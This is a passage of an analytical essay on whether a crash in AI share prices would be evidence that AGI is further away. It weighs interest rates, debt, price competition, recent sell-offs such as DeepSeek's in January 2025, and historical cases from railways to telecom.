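Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron proposed that AI makes American government debt safer. Faster growth would bring in more tax, so investors would accept a lower yield. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change. Corporate bond yields also fell around the releases that moved AGI forecasts earlier, with no sign that the gap between corporate and government yields widened. These results count against the debt explanation, though not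 decisively, because AI news may also change how safe companies look.

Growth might also have no effect on rates. Extra money could remain valuable however rich people become if AI keeps creating goods they badly want, or if they care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. Chow and colleagues accepted both exceptions, although the risk of extinction would raise rates in either case. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objected that "economic growth" is not really one thing.

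Central bankers and investors also disagree about how AI will affect the neutral rate, the real interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, the asset manager PIMCO reports that a growing share of central bankers think AI will raise it, but PIMCO found little support for this in the existing evidence. It thought AI might lower neutral rates over the medium term, as people saved more out of caution and government finances improved, even if AI raised growth later.

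### Reading a crash in AI shares together with real yields

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) proposed looking at interest rates and asset prices together. If investors expected transformative AGI, interest rates and the share prices of companies that own or supply it should both be high. A crash in AI shares and a fall in real yields would suggest that investors had become less confident that it was coming. But if good AI news lowers yields, the same combination would suggest almost the opposite.

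| What happens as AI shares crash | If good AI news raises real yields | If good AI news lowers real yields | Causes unrelated to beliefs about AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term real yields fall | Investors expect transformative AI later, or not at all | Investors expect faster progress, but less of the profit for AI companies | A recession, a rush into safe assets, or less borrowing to build data centres |
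| Long-term real yields rise | Investors expect transformative AI sooner, but with less profit for AI companies or more danger | Investors are disappointed with AI | Investors demand higher returns on everything, or governments borrow more |
| Long-term real yields hardly change | Investors have mostly changed their minds about AI companies | Investors have mostly changed their minds about AI companies | A problem at a few large companies |

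Good technical news can bring down AI shares. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its open model R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later Nvidia lost a record $589 billion of market value. Björkegren cites reports that attributed the fall to DeepSeek. He also found tentative signs that shares in American AI companies tended to do worse around releases of open models, when yields rose. A crash in AI shares with rising real yields might therefore mean that AI had become cheaper and more widely available, which is no reason to expect AGI later.

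Falling yields are especially hard to interpret, because a crash can lower them even if nobody changes their mind about AI. Investors who sell shares often buy government bonds for safety, and central banks cut rates when they fear a recession. A forecaster can partly separate these effects by comparing maturities. If the 10-year real yield falls by 1 point and the 20-year yield by half a point, the implied rate for the second decade has not changed. Investors have probably become more pessimistic about the next few years without revising their views of the second decade. A fall in the implied rate for that decade would be more relevant to AGI.

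The effect of AI beliefs on interest rates may still be too small to detect. In the model from the 2023 post, the 30-year real rate would fall by 0.6 percentage points if investors cut their probability of transformative AI by 2043 from 20% to 10%. The American 30-year real rate rose by 2 points during 2022, and Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks' policies were much more plausible causes than AI.

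The research on model releases also includes little bad news about AI. Yields did not rise around the 13 releases that moved the Metaculus forecast later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really disappointing, because around the same time forecasters became slightly more confident, on average, that human-level AI would exist by 2040. No one has yet seen how bonds respond when investors conclude that AI progress has stalled, and it could be a mistake to assume that they would do the opposite of what they do after good news.

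A forecaster who is unsure whether good AI news raises or lowers real yields can learn less from a fall in yields, as an invented example shows. AI shares have crashed, and the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the cause was a loss of faith in transformative AI. If good AI news raises yields, they fall in 70% of crashes with that cause and in 50% of other crashes. If good AI news lowers yields, they fall in 30% of crashes with that cause and still in 50% of others. The forecaster then learns that yields have fallen. Someone certain that good AI news raises yields should increase their estimate from 30% to about 38%. Someone 75% confident of this should increase it to 34%, and someone who thinks the two directions equally likely should leave it at 30%.

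## Which causes of a crash would be evidence about AI capability?

The worked example included only two causes of a crash, a shortage of finance and a stall in AI progress. Real crashes can have other causes, some of which are signs that AI is advancing faster than investors expected. Each cause should affect some assets more than others, so a forecaster can partly identify the cause by checking which prices fell and which did not.

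### Interest rates and debt

*Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) calculates the revenue OpenAI needs to justify its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. If investors demand a 10% return and the company eventually keeps a quarter of its revenue as free cash flow (the cash left after costs, taxes and investment), it needs $571 billion a year by the tenth year. The paper's formula implies that the same revenue would support a valuation of about $600 billion if investors demanded 12%, and about $380 billion if they demanded 15%. A rise in the return investors demand could therefore cut OpenAI's value by more than half even if its revenue met their expectations.

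If rising interest rates cause the crash, long-term government bonds should fall too, along with shares in other companies whose profits lie far in the future, while people go on using AI as before. Something similar happened in 2022, when real interest rates rose sharply and Nvidia's shares fell steeply until a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anyone who had moved their AGI estimate later because of that fall would soon have had reason to move it back. Higher rates would be evidence about AGI only if they rose because investors expected AI to speed up growth, and they would then be a reason to expect AGI sooner.

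Debt can cause a crash even if interest rates stay the same. Suppose a data-centre operator has borrowed $8 billion, due in five years, against buildings and chips worth $10 billion. If similar data centres lose a quarter of their value, the operator's assets are worth $7.5 billion and no lender will refinance the whole loan. The operator may go bankrupt even though its tenant is still paying rent. AI developers have large fixed commitments too. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic owes at least $518 billion for infrastructure over about a decade, and must pay roughly 80% of it whether or not it uses the capacity. Many of Anthropic's large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts.

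The bonds and shares of the most indebted companies should fall first in a debt crisis, and companies that pay for construction out of their profits should suffer less. No AI crash before October 2026 was mainly a debt crisis. The closest precedent is the fall in Nvidia's shares during the banking collapse of 2008.

However, lenders may refuse to renew a loan because they have learned that the tenants are using less computing power than planned. The debt crisis would then be the first public sign of that shortfall, so a forecaster should check whether AI usage weakened before credit did. If usage did not weaken first, the crisis is almost no evidence about capability, although the lost funding may still delay AI development.

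### Price competition

Competition can cut an AI company's profits even as the technology improves. Suppose investors demand a 15% annual return and expect OpenAI's long-run profit margin to be 40%. On Peterson's figures, the company needs $797 billion in annual revenue by the tenth year to justify its $852 billion valuation. If rivals force the margin down to 25% and revenue doesn't change, the same calculation gives a value of about $520 billion, 39% less.

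In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked third on a widely used index of AI performance. It cost about half as much per token (a fragment of text that models read and write) as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, found that shares in other Chinese developers fell the most. Zhipu AI, which had the best open model until then, fell 35.1% in two days, and MiniMax fell 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI but have large businesses elsewhere, fell less than 1.5%.

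Taboga did not attribute the price changes to the release alone, because the war between the United States and Iran escalated in the same week and chip shares were already falling. But war and interest rates don't easily explain why Zhipu's shares and Alibaba's moved differently. If competition was the reason, Zhipu lost a third of its value because another company had built a better model. That would be evidence of AI progress, so a forecaster who lengthened their timeline in response would have misread it.

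When companies compete on price, usage usually grows much faster than revenue. Peterson notes that OpenAI's share of the AI traffic handled by the cloud company Vercel nearly doubled between June and July 2026 when measured in tokens, but grew only about 15% when valued at published prices, according to Vercel's figures.

### The DeepSeek fall of January 2025

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, but DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek had said the underlying model cost $5.6 million to train, excluding earlier research and experiments, while Stanford University's AI Index had estimated that GPT-4 cost $79 million. Most of the figures for DeepSeek's models came from the company itself, and some later analysts doubted them.

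Nvidia's record loss came on Monday 27 January, a week after the release, when its share price fell 17%. The table compares price changes around the two releases, using Taboga's figures.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
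| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |

The usual explanation is that investors expected developers to need fewer chips. If a company could train an excellent model for a few million dollars, forecasts of demand for Nvidia's products were too high. The share price changes fit this explanation fairly well. Chip companies lost the most, while Meta, which buys enormous numbers of chips and gives away its own models, gained.

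Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that DeepSeek's costs were roughly what anyone following the field should have expected. According to Data Center Dynamics, he reasoned that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had been falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek's base model was perhaps a factor of two behind the best American ones, so a training cost about eight times lower than that of American models developed a year earlier was on trend. Amodei ran a competitor and was calling for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But if he was right, a well-informed forecaster learned nothing about the pace of progress.

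Others doubted that cheap AI was bad for Nvidia. Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* pointed out that DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, and that R1 had been available for a week before the shares fell. Data on R1's popularity and outside analyses of its costs appeared only in the days after the release, which helps explain the delay. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, also argued that DeepSeek might not be the danger to Nvidia that many people assumed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further and argued that the news should have raised AI share prices if it moved them at all.

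Demand for chips did not fall. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 and almost doubled within a year. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, weekly usage rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Taboga calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of a resource rises because it becomes cheaper to use. Nvidia's revenue might have grown as fast without DeepSeek, but investors who sold because they expected demand to shrink were wrong over that period.

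None of these explanations gives a reason to expect AGI later. If DeepSeek had found a much cheaper method, other developers could copy it and make more progress with the same money. If its costs were on trend, or the fall was a panic, the forecast should have barely changed. A forecaster who applied the likelihood ratio for a crash of unknown cause would have wrongly moved their estimate later.

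### The software sell-off of early 2026

At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that let Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work, handle tasks such as legal review, sales and financial analysis. *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026) reported that some investors saw Cowork as a possible replacement for widely used business software. Within days, Thomson Reuters shares had fallen 16% and LegalZoom shares almost 20%. Anthropic then released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and shares in the financial data company FactSet fell 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*).

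Investors also worried about how software companies charge. Many of these companies charge a fee for each employee who uses the product, so they would lose revenue if AI allowed their customers to employ fewer people. The S&P 500 software and services index fell more than 26% between late January and its low point in April.

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, tested whether shares in the companies most exposed to AI agents fell most. He studied 31 companies around several announcements, including news in late February that Anthropic's agents could modernise old computer code. To remove movements common to the sector, he compared each share with a group of seven large software and infrastructure companies. Over three trading days, shares in eight companies that earn money by maintaining or modernising old systems did 6.4% worse than that group.

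The same announcement should have helped banks and insurers, because they run many old systems and would pay less to replace them. Yet sixteen financial companies did 2.6% worse than the comparison group. Investors may have thought that AI threatened these companies in other ways, or sold without distinguishing companies that supply old technology from those that use it. The sample is small and Gong presents the results as exploratory, but they suggest that investors reacted to capability news without carefully working out its consequences.

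Companies that benefit from AI tend to move the other way. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases of leading models and found that shares that usually rise with AI use did better than others around those dates. So a technology index that contains both AI suppliers and the companies AI might replace can fall on good news about AI. The software sell-off was not an AI market crash as defined here, because the software companies' value did not rest mainly on AI, but many headlines would have described it as one.

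The fall was some evidence that AI agents were better than investors had thought, but weak evidence for a forecaster who could try the agents. The later recovery weakened it further. Sunil (2026), in *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*, reported that by early October the index had reached its highest level since November 2025. Analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% to 20.6%. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, argued that investors had misunderstood which companies AI would harm, since Salesforce holds customer data that every AI agent needs, while competing AI models are becoming interchangeable.

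A forecaster who shortened their timeline when software shares fell should have lengthened it somewhat when the shares recovered. The two changes need not cancel exactly, because investors seem to have concluded that AI would replace software companies more slowly than they had feared, or would help them, and either could happen even if AI is very capable.

### The September 2026 fall

On Saturday 12 September 2026 Amodei called for stronger safety measures and a slower pace of AI development, after alarming demonstrations of what AI models could do in cyberattacks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him. On Monday Nvidia fell 3.4% and the memory-chip maker Micron 5.3%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). The Nasdaq lost only 0.6%.

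Some of the biggest spenders on AI gained. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that Alphabet rose almost 2% during the morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%. The analyst Gil Luria told her that if AI progress slowed, these companies could stop building data centres and collect the income from the ones they already had. Their spending would then fall faster than their revenue. Nvidia would not have this protection, because its revenue comes from its customers' spending.

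Other news that day was also bad for shares. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reported a 30-year government bond yield of 5.38%, and traders put the chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday at 88%. Oil prices were rising because of conflict in the Middle East. But higher interest rates and oil prices do not easily explain why Microsoft rose while Nvidia fell, so the calls for a slowdown probably had some effect.

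A forecaster had two reasons to update that weekend, in opposite directions. The demonstrations suggested that models were more capable than outsiders knew, but a real slowdown, chosen by developers or governments, would delay AGI. Luria doubted that a slowdown was happening, since no developer had announced that it would stop training new models. The analyst Dan Ives expected other companies to use any pause by OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up, and noted that China was not slowing down. The fall in share prices added little evidence, because everybody could read Amodei's essay.

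The September fall is more useful as a guide to what future crashes might look like. Whenever investors expect less construction, shares in chip companies should fall and shares in the hyperscalers may rise. Investors could expect this because developers have agreed to slow down or because larger models have stopped getting better, and we can't tell which from share prices alone.

### What a real capability stall would look like

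Developers plan large training runs using scaling laws, formulas fitted to past results that predict how a model's errors will shrink as its computing power grows. If several developers trained much larger models and the errors stopped shrinking as predicted, that would be strong evidence against the method that most short timelines depend on. A continued fall in errors with no improvement at useful work would be almost as serious. If a developer cannot afford the next run or lacks the text to train on, progress may also slow, but the method has not been tested at that scale and the scaling law could still be correct.

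One disappointing model is not enough to show that AI progress has stalled. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, looked unimpressive beside smaller models of the same year. But it had received less reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, so its weaknesses were poor evidence about the limits of making models larger. A stall would be much more convincing if it affected several companies using different methods and lasted more than one generation of models.

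Departing customers would also be strong evidence if they left because the systems could not do the work. Taboga mentions the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Anthropic lost revenue, but Lindy was using as much AI as before. It would be stronger evidence if companies gave the work back to people after a serious trial, particularly if they did not return when better models came out.

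The results from early 2026 suggest a way to recognise a stall from share prices. If investors sold shares in business software and outsourcing companies because they expected AI to replace those companies soon, the shares should recover when investors decide that it won't. A crash in which Nvidia's share price halves and these companies' shares rise would therefore fit a stall. If rising interest rates caused the crash, both should fall. The test assumes that investors react to bad news about AI in the opposite way to good news, and there has been no clear case of a stall to check this against.

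A stall might not hurt every AI developer. A developer earns much more from a model that remains the best available for three years than from one that a rival overtakes in six months, and it can spend less on a successor. Luria made a similar point about data centres. Developers with steady customers could therefore become more profitable after progress slowed, although their investors would have to give up hope of much larger gains later.

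No fall in AI shares before October 2026 clearly came from a stall in AI capability. If a later one does, it will provide evidence beyond the published test results only if it reveals facts that developers had kept private, such as a failed training run or cancelled chip orders.

### Does a bubble show that language models will not lead to AGI?

Some people would greatly revise their estimates of when AGI will arrive after any serious AI crash, because they think they already know its cause. The Effective Altruism Forum author who hoped for soul-searching after a crash expects a bubble to pop because language models are fundamentally limited. The author cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that improving a model by a whole GPT generation through reinforcement learning would take about a million times the computing power developers then used in training. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's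 chief scientist, had said that the age of scaling was over. In a survey of AI experts, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

On this view, we should expect weak profits from systems that fail outside the situations they were trained on. The author also gave a fair warning about how believers would avoid learning from a crash. Some would claim that developers had held back their systems' true abilities for safety reasons, and others would postpone their predicted date by a year, then by another.

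One participant in the discussion below the post noticed that analysts' reports value AI companies as makers of fairly ordinary office software and hardly mention AGI. The participant argued that a crash could still be evidence that AGI is far away, even if share prices contain no hope of AGI for investors to lose. The argument relied on a comparison with chess. A computer that cannot learn to play chess is certainly not close to AGI, although one that plays well may be nowhere near it either. By the same reasoning, if AI fails even as office software, AGI must be far away. This is a strong argument for a large update after a crash, provided that the crash happened because the software did not work.

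The LessWrong post about language models being a bubble makes a shorter argument: if language models were a quick path to AGI, AI companies would soon earn enough to justify almost any share price, so there would be no bubble. A bubble would therefore mean that language models are not a quick path to AGI. The argument is a serious one because investors have strong reasons to find out whether such a valuable product is coming.

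Some of the evidence behind both posts is now out of date. They date from late 2025, when they could cite weak revenue and few useful applications. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from a little over $5 billion in August 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, according to the company announcements that Peterson collected. Anthropic was still losing money in 2025, and a fast-growing company can be overpriced, but businesses do not increase their spending ninefold on something with no practical use. The survey was also about scaling up current approaches, so an expert who answered "unlikely" could still have seen a substantial chance of AGI from those approaches, or have expected AGI soon from new ones.

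The argument from a bubble depends on the unstated premise that the companies that make AGI would collect much of its value. The LessWrong author accepts that AI could be completely transformational during a bubble if developers cannot capture the value, since free models are only months behind the best ones and limit what anybody can charge. Peterson argues more generally that the profits from a productive technology may go to whoever controls the factories, distribution or other assets needed to sell it.

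The premise may still partly hold, because AGI might be so valuable that a small share of its value would justify the companies' valuations. Peterson estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together need annual revenue of $2.79 trillion in ten years to justify theirs, if investors demand a 15% return and the companies keep a quarter of their revenue. If investors accept 10% and the companies keep 40%, they need $733 billion. If AGI did work worth $20 trillion a year to customers, a made-up figure, the two companies would need to collect about 14% of that in the first case and less than 4% in the second. But competition could leave them with only an ordinary return, however large the market was.

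The argument works better for chipmakers and data centres. If AGI could do most intellectual work, the computers that run it would probably be scarce, and competition between developers would not remove that scarcity. Mowshowitz thought Nvidia's older chips could become almost worthless by 2028, as some had predicted, only if computing power had become so plentiful that developers could scale up enormously, or if AI had turned out to have few uses. He found neither likely. So if the rent for older chips collapses in a crash because customers do not want the computing power, the case for a large update is much stronger than if only the share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic have fallen.

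Mowshowitz also denied that falling prices would show the technology had failed. In autumn 2025 he put about a 25% chance on the Nasdaq falling by a fifth within the next few years and staying that low for six months. He argued that if AI share prices reflect some chance of an enormous payoff, they must also be able to fall a long way when that payoff looks less likely or more distant. In his view, AI might disappoint investors for a while, bring down the market, and still transform the economy or kill everyone. He accepted that a crash could follow a real change in what people expected AI to be able to do, but thought it usually would not. He said he would probably buy more shares if prices fell.

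His view is more reasonable when nobody knows why prices fell. The sceptics have a stronger case if AI usage falls first, chip rental prices collapse and customers go back to employing people. A crash without those signs should count only modestly against AGI arriving soon, because investors can overpay for companies whose technology goes on to succeed.

### Slow adoption

A crash would be hardest to interpret if AI companies earned less than investors expected because customers were slow to use the technology. The customers themselves sometimes cause the delay. Ives argued during the software sell-off that large organisations cannot quickly change their established ways of working. Peterson notes that usage grows only as customers connect AI to their systems and redesign their work around it. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who will help customers do this.

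A missing ability and a legal requirement can have similar effects on AI spending. Suppose an AI system handles 95% of an insurer's claims correctly, but nobody can tell in advance which ones it will get wrong. Employees must still check every claim, so the insurer saves little and buys little AI. Another insurer has a system that almost never makes a mistake, but the regulator requires a person to sign each decision. Both insurers spend less than investors hoped, but only the first one's low spending is evidence that AI lacks something it would need to be AGI.

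AI companies' own use of AI is a helpful comparison, because their employees know the systems well and have few old procedures to protect. If AI greatly speeds up their work while banks and hospitals hardly use it, the banks and hospitals are probably just slow to adopt it. If even AI companies stop finding new uses for it, it is more likely that AI lacks the necessary abilities. OpenAI has reported that firms already using ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 were generating about four times as much text with it by March 2026. This suggests that customers who get past the initial difficulties find more uses for AI, although early adopters are probably more enthusiastic than most.

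A forecaster can also watch how customers respond when a better model comes out. If they quickly expand their use without reorganising anything, the earlier model's limitations were holding them back. If they don't, their own procedures may be the obstacle, or the new model may still lack what they need. A supplier may also earn little because it has no more computing power to sell. Moonshot, for example, temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to Kimi K3 because it could not serve them all.

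The software recovery of 2026 shows that slow adoption is ambiguous as evidence of AI capability. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Disrupting Software Companies—but Not as Fast as Many Feared* (2026) noted that Salesforce and Workday had been financially strong even as their shares fell. Analysts at the research firm Gartner had written in February that Anthropic's tools could disrupt individual office tasks but could not replace the software that runs critical operations. The tools may have been too unreliable, or replacing such software may take years however capable the tools are. One investment strategist told Reuters that the real test would come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres would make AI coding a bigger threat.

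Slow adoption by itself delays transformative AI but not AGI, so the update to an AGI forecast depends on the probability that missing abilities caused the crash. Suppose a forecaster puts that probability at 30% and treats missing abilities as a capability stall. With the figures in the worked example, a 40% forecast then falls to about 31%.

### Causes, signs and updates

The last column of the table shows how learning the cause changes a forecast. It leaves out any delay from lost investment.

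| Cause of the crash | Telltale signs | Direction of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Long-term bonds and other shares with distant profits fall too; AI usage holds up | Almost none, unless rates rose because investors expect AI to speed up growth |
| Debt that companies cannot refinance | The most indebted data-centre operators fall first; their tenants keep paying | Almost none, unless AI usage weakened before credit did |
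| Price competition | Developers without other businesses fall most; usage grows faster than revenue | None, or AGI slightly sooner |
| A much cheaper way to build AI | Chipmakers fall and some large buyers of chips gain; a low-cost model matches the best | AGI sooner, if the saving is real and was not already expected |
| Fear that AI will replace existing products | Software and outsourcing companies fall; AI suppliers hold up | AGI somewhat sooner, with a partial reversal if the shares recover |
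| A deliberate slowdown | Chipmakers fall and hyperscalers rise after public calls for restraint | Later if developers really slow down, but the reason for the calls may be faster progress |
| Slow adoption | Revenue disappoints while test results keep improving | Transformative AI later; AGI later only as far as missing abilities are to blame |
| A capability stall | Larger models disappoint at several developers; customers give work back to people; chip rents fall; software shares recover | AGI much later |

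## Did earlier crashes in technology shares predict slower technology?

When nobody can tell why AI shares have crashed, a forecaster can still ask how often earlier crashes in technology shares came before a slowdown in the technology itself. The usual examples are railways and the internet, which the public used more and more while investors lost enormous sums on them. But people remember these cases because the technologies succeeded. A fair answer also needs to include technologies that disappointed, and to consider how often shares crash after a boom whether or not the technology slows.

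### How often steep rises end in a crash

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, found 40 cases between 1928 and 2012 in which an American industry's shares returned at least 100% in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of these cases the shares then crashed, which the paper defines as a fall of at least 40% from some point in the next two years. The chance of a crash was about 20% after an industry had beaten the market by 50 points, 53% after 100 points and 80% after 150.

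Eugene Fama holds that nobody can identify a bubble in advance. Greenwood and colleagues found that he was right about average returns. Shares gained an average of 7% in the year after a run-up and had no net gain after two years, much like the rest of the market. Some industries kept rising. Aircraft makers' shares had four run-ups without a crash, and software shares had two, in 1978 and 1992, before losing 60% after a third in 1999.

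Eighteen of the 21 crashes were falls of more than half, so 45% of the 40 run-ups ended in something like an AI market crash. The worked example's 44% overall chance of a crash within two years is therefore reasonable for an industry that has just had a rise of this kind. However, the run-ups were not all independent. Four of the crashes were in computing and electronics industries that fell together after 2000, and four more belonged to the boom that ended in 1929. Outside the United States, Greenwood and colleagues counted 53 crashes after 107 run-ups, many of which also shared a cause.

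Goetzmann and colleagues repeated the test on older data, from 1871 to 1938, and found 52 booms. Prices were again flat on average afterwards. Crashes were more frequent than usual after a boom, but so were further large gains, because shares that have just risen steeply tend to remain volatile. A crash after a boom therefore does not need a special explanation based on the technology. These studies cover only share prices, so what happened to the technology afterwards can be learned only from the history of each industry.

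### British railways after 1845

In 1845 the British Parliament authorised around 3,000 miles of railway, about as much as in the previous 15 years, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*. Share prices peaked that summer and had fallen 64% by the end of 1849. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, blames bad forecasts more than fraud. Promoters had told investors that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. The lines cost 50% to 100% more, and most seem to have brought in only £1,000 to £1,500. A line that cost £35,000 a mile and brought in £1,250 a mile each year would have returned less than 4% a year, before paying for staff and coal.

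The table uses Odlyzko's figures for miles in service and revenue per mile. The other two columns follow from them.

| Year | Miles in service | Miles added | Revenue per mile | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,536 | 296 | £3,470 | £8.8 million |
| 1846 | 3,142 | 606 | £3,300 | £10.4 million |
| 1847 | 3,945 | 803 | £2,870 | £11.3 million |
| 1848 | 5,127 | 1,182 | £2,560 | £13.1 million |
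| 1849 | 5,996 | 869 | £2,100 | £12.6 million |
| 1850 | 6,621 | 625 | £2,080 | £13.8 million |
| 1851 | 6,890 | 269 | £2,220 | £15.3 million |

Customers spent 74% more on railways in 1851 than in 1845, so the fall in share prices did not predict a fall in use. Construction did slow, but only after a delay, because companies were still finishing lines that Parliament had approved during the boom. The miles they added each year kept rising until 1848. By 1851 they were adding 77% fewer miles than at the peak, and new capital investment had almost stopped.

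Investors remained wary of railways long after the crash. According to *Railway mania of the 1860s*, almost nobody in Britain wanted to buy ordinary railway shares in 1860, although everybody wanted railways. Construction still revived, and companies built roughly half of the mileage added after 1860 in a few years of the 1860s. The network reached about 20,000 miles around 1914.

An earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, had also ended in a collapse of share prices, but investment continued, prices recovered, and investors did well. Critics in the 1830s had called railways complete financial failures that paid dividends out of new investors' money. The pamphleteer Arthur Smith repeated the charge in 1848 and predicted that dividends would stop when the new money did, but they only shrank. British investors thus saw two railway crashes in little more than a decade. Buying after the first was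 profitable, while returns were poor for years after the second, even though the trains worked both times.

### Internet and telecom companies after 2000

The Nasdaq index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and had lost the whole gain by October 2002 (Pástor and Veronesi 2009, *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*). Before the crash, telecom companies laid optical fibre to carry the internet traffic they expected. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman 2003) traced the telecom boom to changes in technology and regulation. These changes made forecasts of the market very uncertain, and the forecasts turned out to be very inaccurate.

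The forecasters' mistake was partly arithmetic. At the end of 1997 the internet took up only about 10% of the bandwidth of American long-distance networks, while business data lines and voice calls took up 45% each. Internet traffic was doubling every year, business data was growing by 40% and voice by 10%. After four years at those rates, every 100 units of demand become about 400 (160 from the internet, 173 from business data and 66 from voice). Over the same four years companies laid enough cable to multiply the length of fibre by five, and better equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold while demand grew about fourfold.

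Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, wrote that the crash came when investors realised how far network capacity exceeded traffic. The bank Merrill Lynch estimated in March 2001 that American networks were using 3% of their capacity on average, and later put the figure for 2002 at 10.7%. Fibre manufacturers objected in Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* that people were reading too much into these numbers, since networks need spare capacity for peaks in traffic. Even so, the industry had built more than it needed. More than 60 telecom companies had gone bankrupt by 2002, and the industry laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the decade, the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* reported.

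Internet traffic kept growing very quickly. Cisco's *The History and Future of Internet Traffic* (2015) gives a worldwide total of 75 million gigabytes a month in 2000 and 13.8 billion in 2010, a 183-fold increase. University of Minnesota estimates for the American backbone, reproduced in Wikipedia's *Internet traffic*, imply roughly 90- to 130-fold growth. In both series, traffic at least doubled in 2001 and again in 2002, while share prices collapsed.

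Growth in internet traffic did slow later, to 42% in 2005 on Cisco's figures. But the growth rate was already falling long before the crash, since traffic had risen eightfold in 1996 and about fourfold in 1997. Investors were right to sell telecom shares because there was too much fibre, but their selling did not mean that people were losing interest in the internet.

### When the technology succeeds and its makers do not

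Share prices can also move sharply over who will profit from a technology. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch used Boston newspapers to reconstruct the price of Bell's telephone shares. The price rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883. Later that year Bell's general manager told shareholders that the telephone business had "passed its experimental stage". By the summer of 1884 the share price had halved, perhaps because rivals were still challenging Bell's patents. It recovered after the Supreme Court upheld the patents in 1887.

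Shareholders in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading American radio company, waited much longer to recover their losses. The share price fell from $568 in 1929 to $15 in 1932 and, even counting dividends, did not return to its peak until the 1960s. By then RCA was making most of its money from television.

Solar power is a more recent example. Clean energy shares lost more than half their value in 2008, during the banking crisis, and were lower still in 2012. Yet the world's solar capacity grew from about 15 gigawatts at the end of 2008 to nearly 500 ten years later, and the price of panels fell from roughly $4 a watt to less than 50 cents. Germany and other countries guaranteed a good price for solar electricity, so developers kept building even as venture capitalists left. Chinese manufacturers expanded so fast that panels became very cheap, which spread the technology but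 also helped to bankrupt several producers, including the main subsidiary of Suntech, once the world's largest producer.

Other clean energy technologies did much worse. In the same years, investors had high hopes for cellulosic ethanol, a fuel made from wood, grass and crop waste. In 2007 the United States set a target of 16 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel a year by 2022, but production never came close.

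### Crashes that came before disappointment

Shares in 3D Systems, a leading maker of 3D printers, lost about 90% of their value between January 2014 and the end of 2015. Enthusiasts had expected families to print household objects at home. The printers worked, but few families had much use for them, and 3D Systems stopped making its home model at the end of 2015. Manufacturers kept finding uses for industrial printers, such as making aircraft parts and medical implants. The crash was therefore a poor guide to the future of 3D printing as a whole, though it was a good one for home printing.

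Genomics is harder to classify. Celera, the company that raced a public project to read the human genome, lost more than nine tenths of its market value between early 2000 and 2002. Its shareholders had hoped that genetic data would soon lead to valuable medicines, but these arrived much more slowly, and Celera never met their expectations. Yet the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $10,000 ten years later. The crash was therefore a useful warning about the pace of new medicines but not about the cost of sequencing.

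### How little these cases can prove

In each of the five industries below, something slowed after the crash and something else kept improving, so the answer depends heavily on what one measures.

| Shares that crashed | What slowed or disappointed | What kept improving |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1845–49 | Construction, from 1849 | Total revenue |
| Internet and telecom, 2000–02 | Fibre-laying | Internet traffic |
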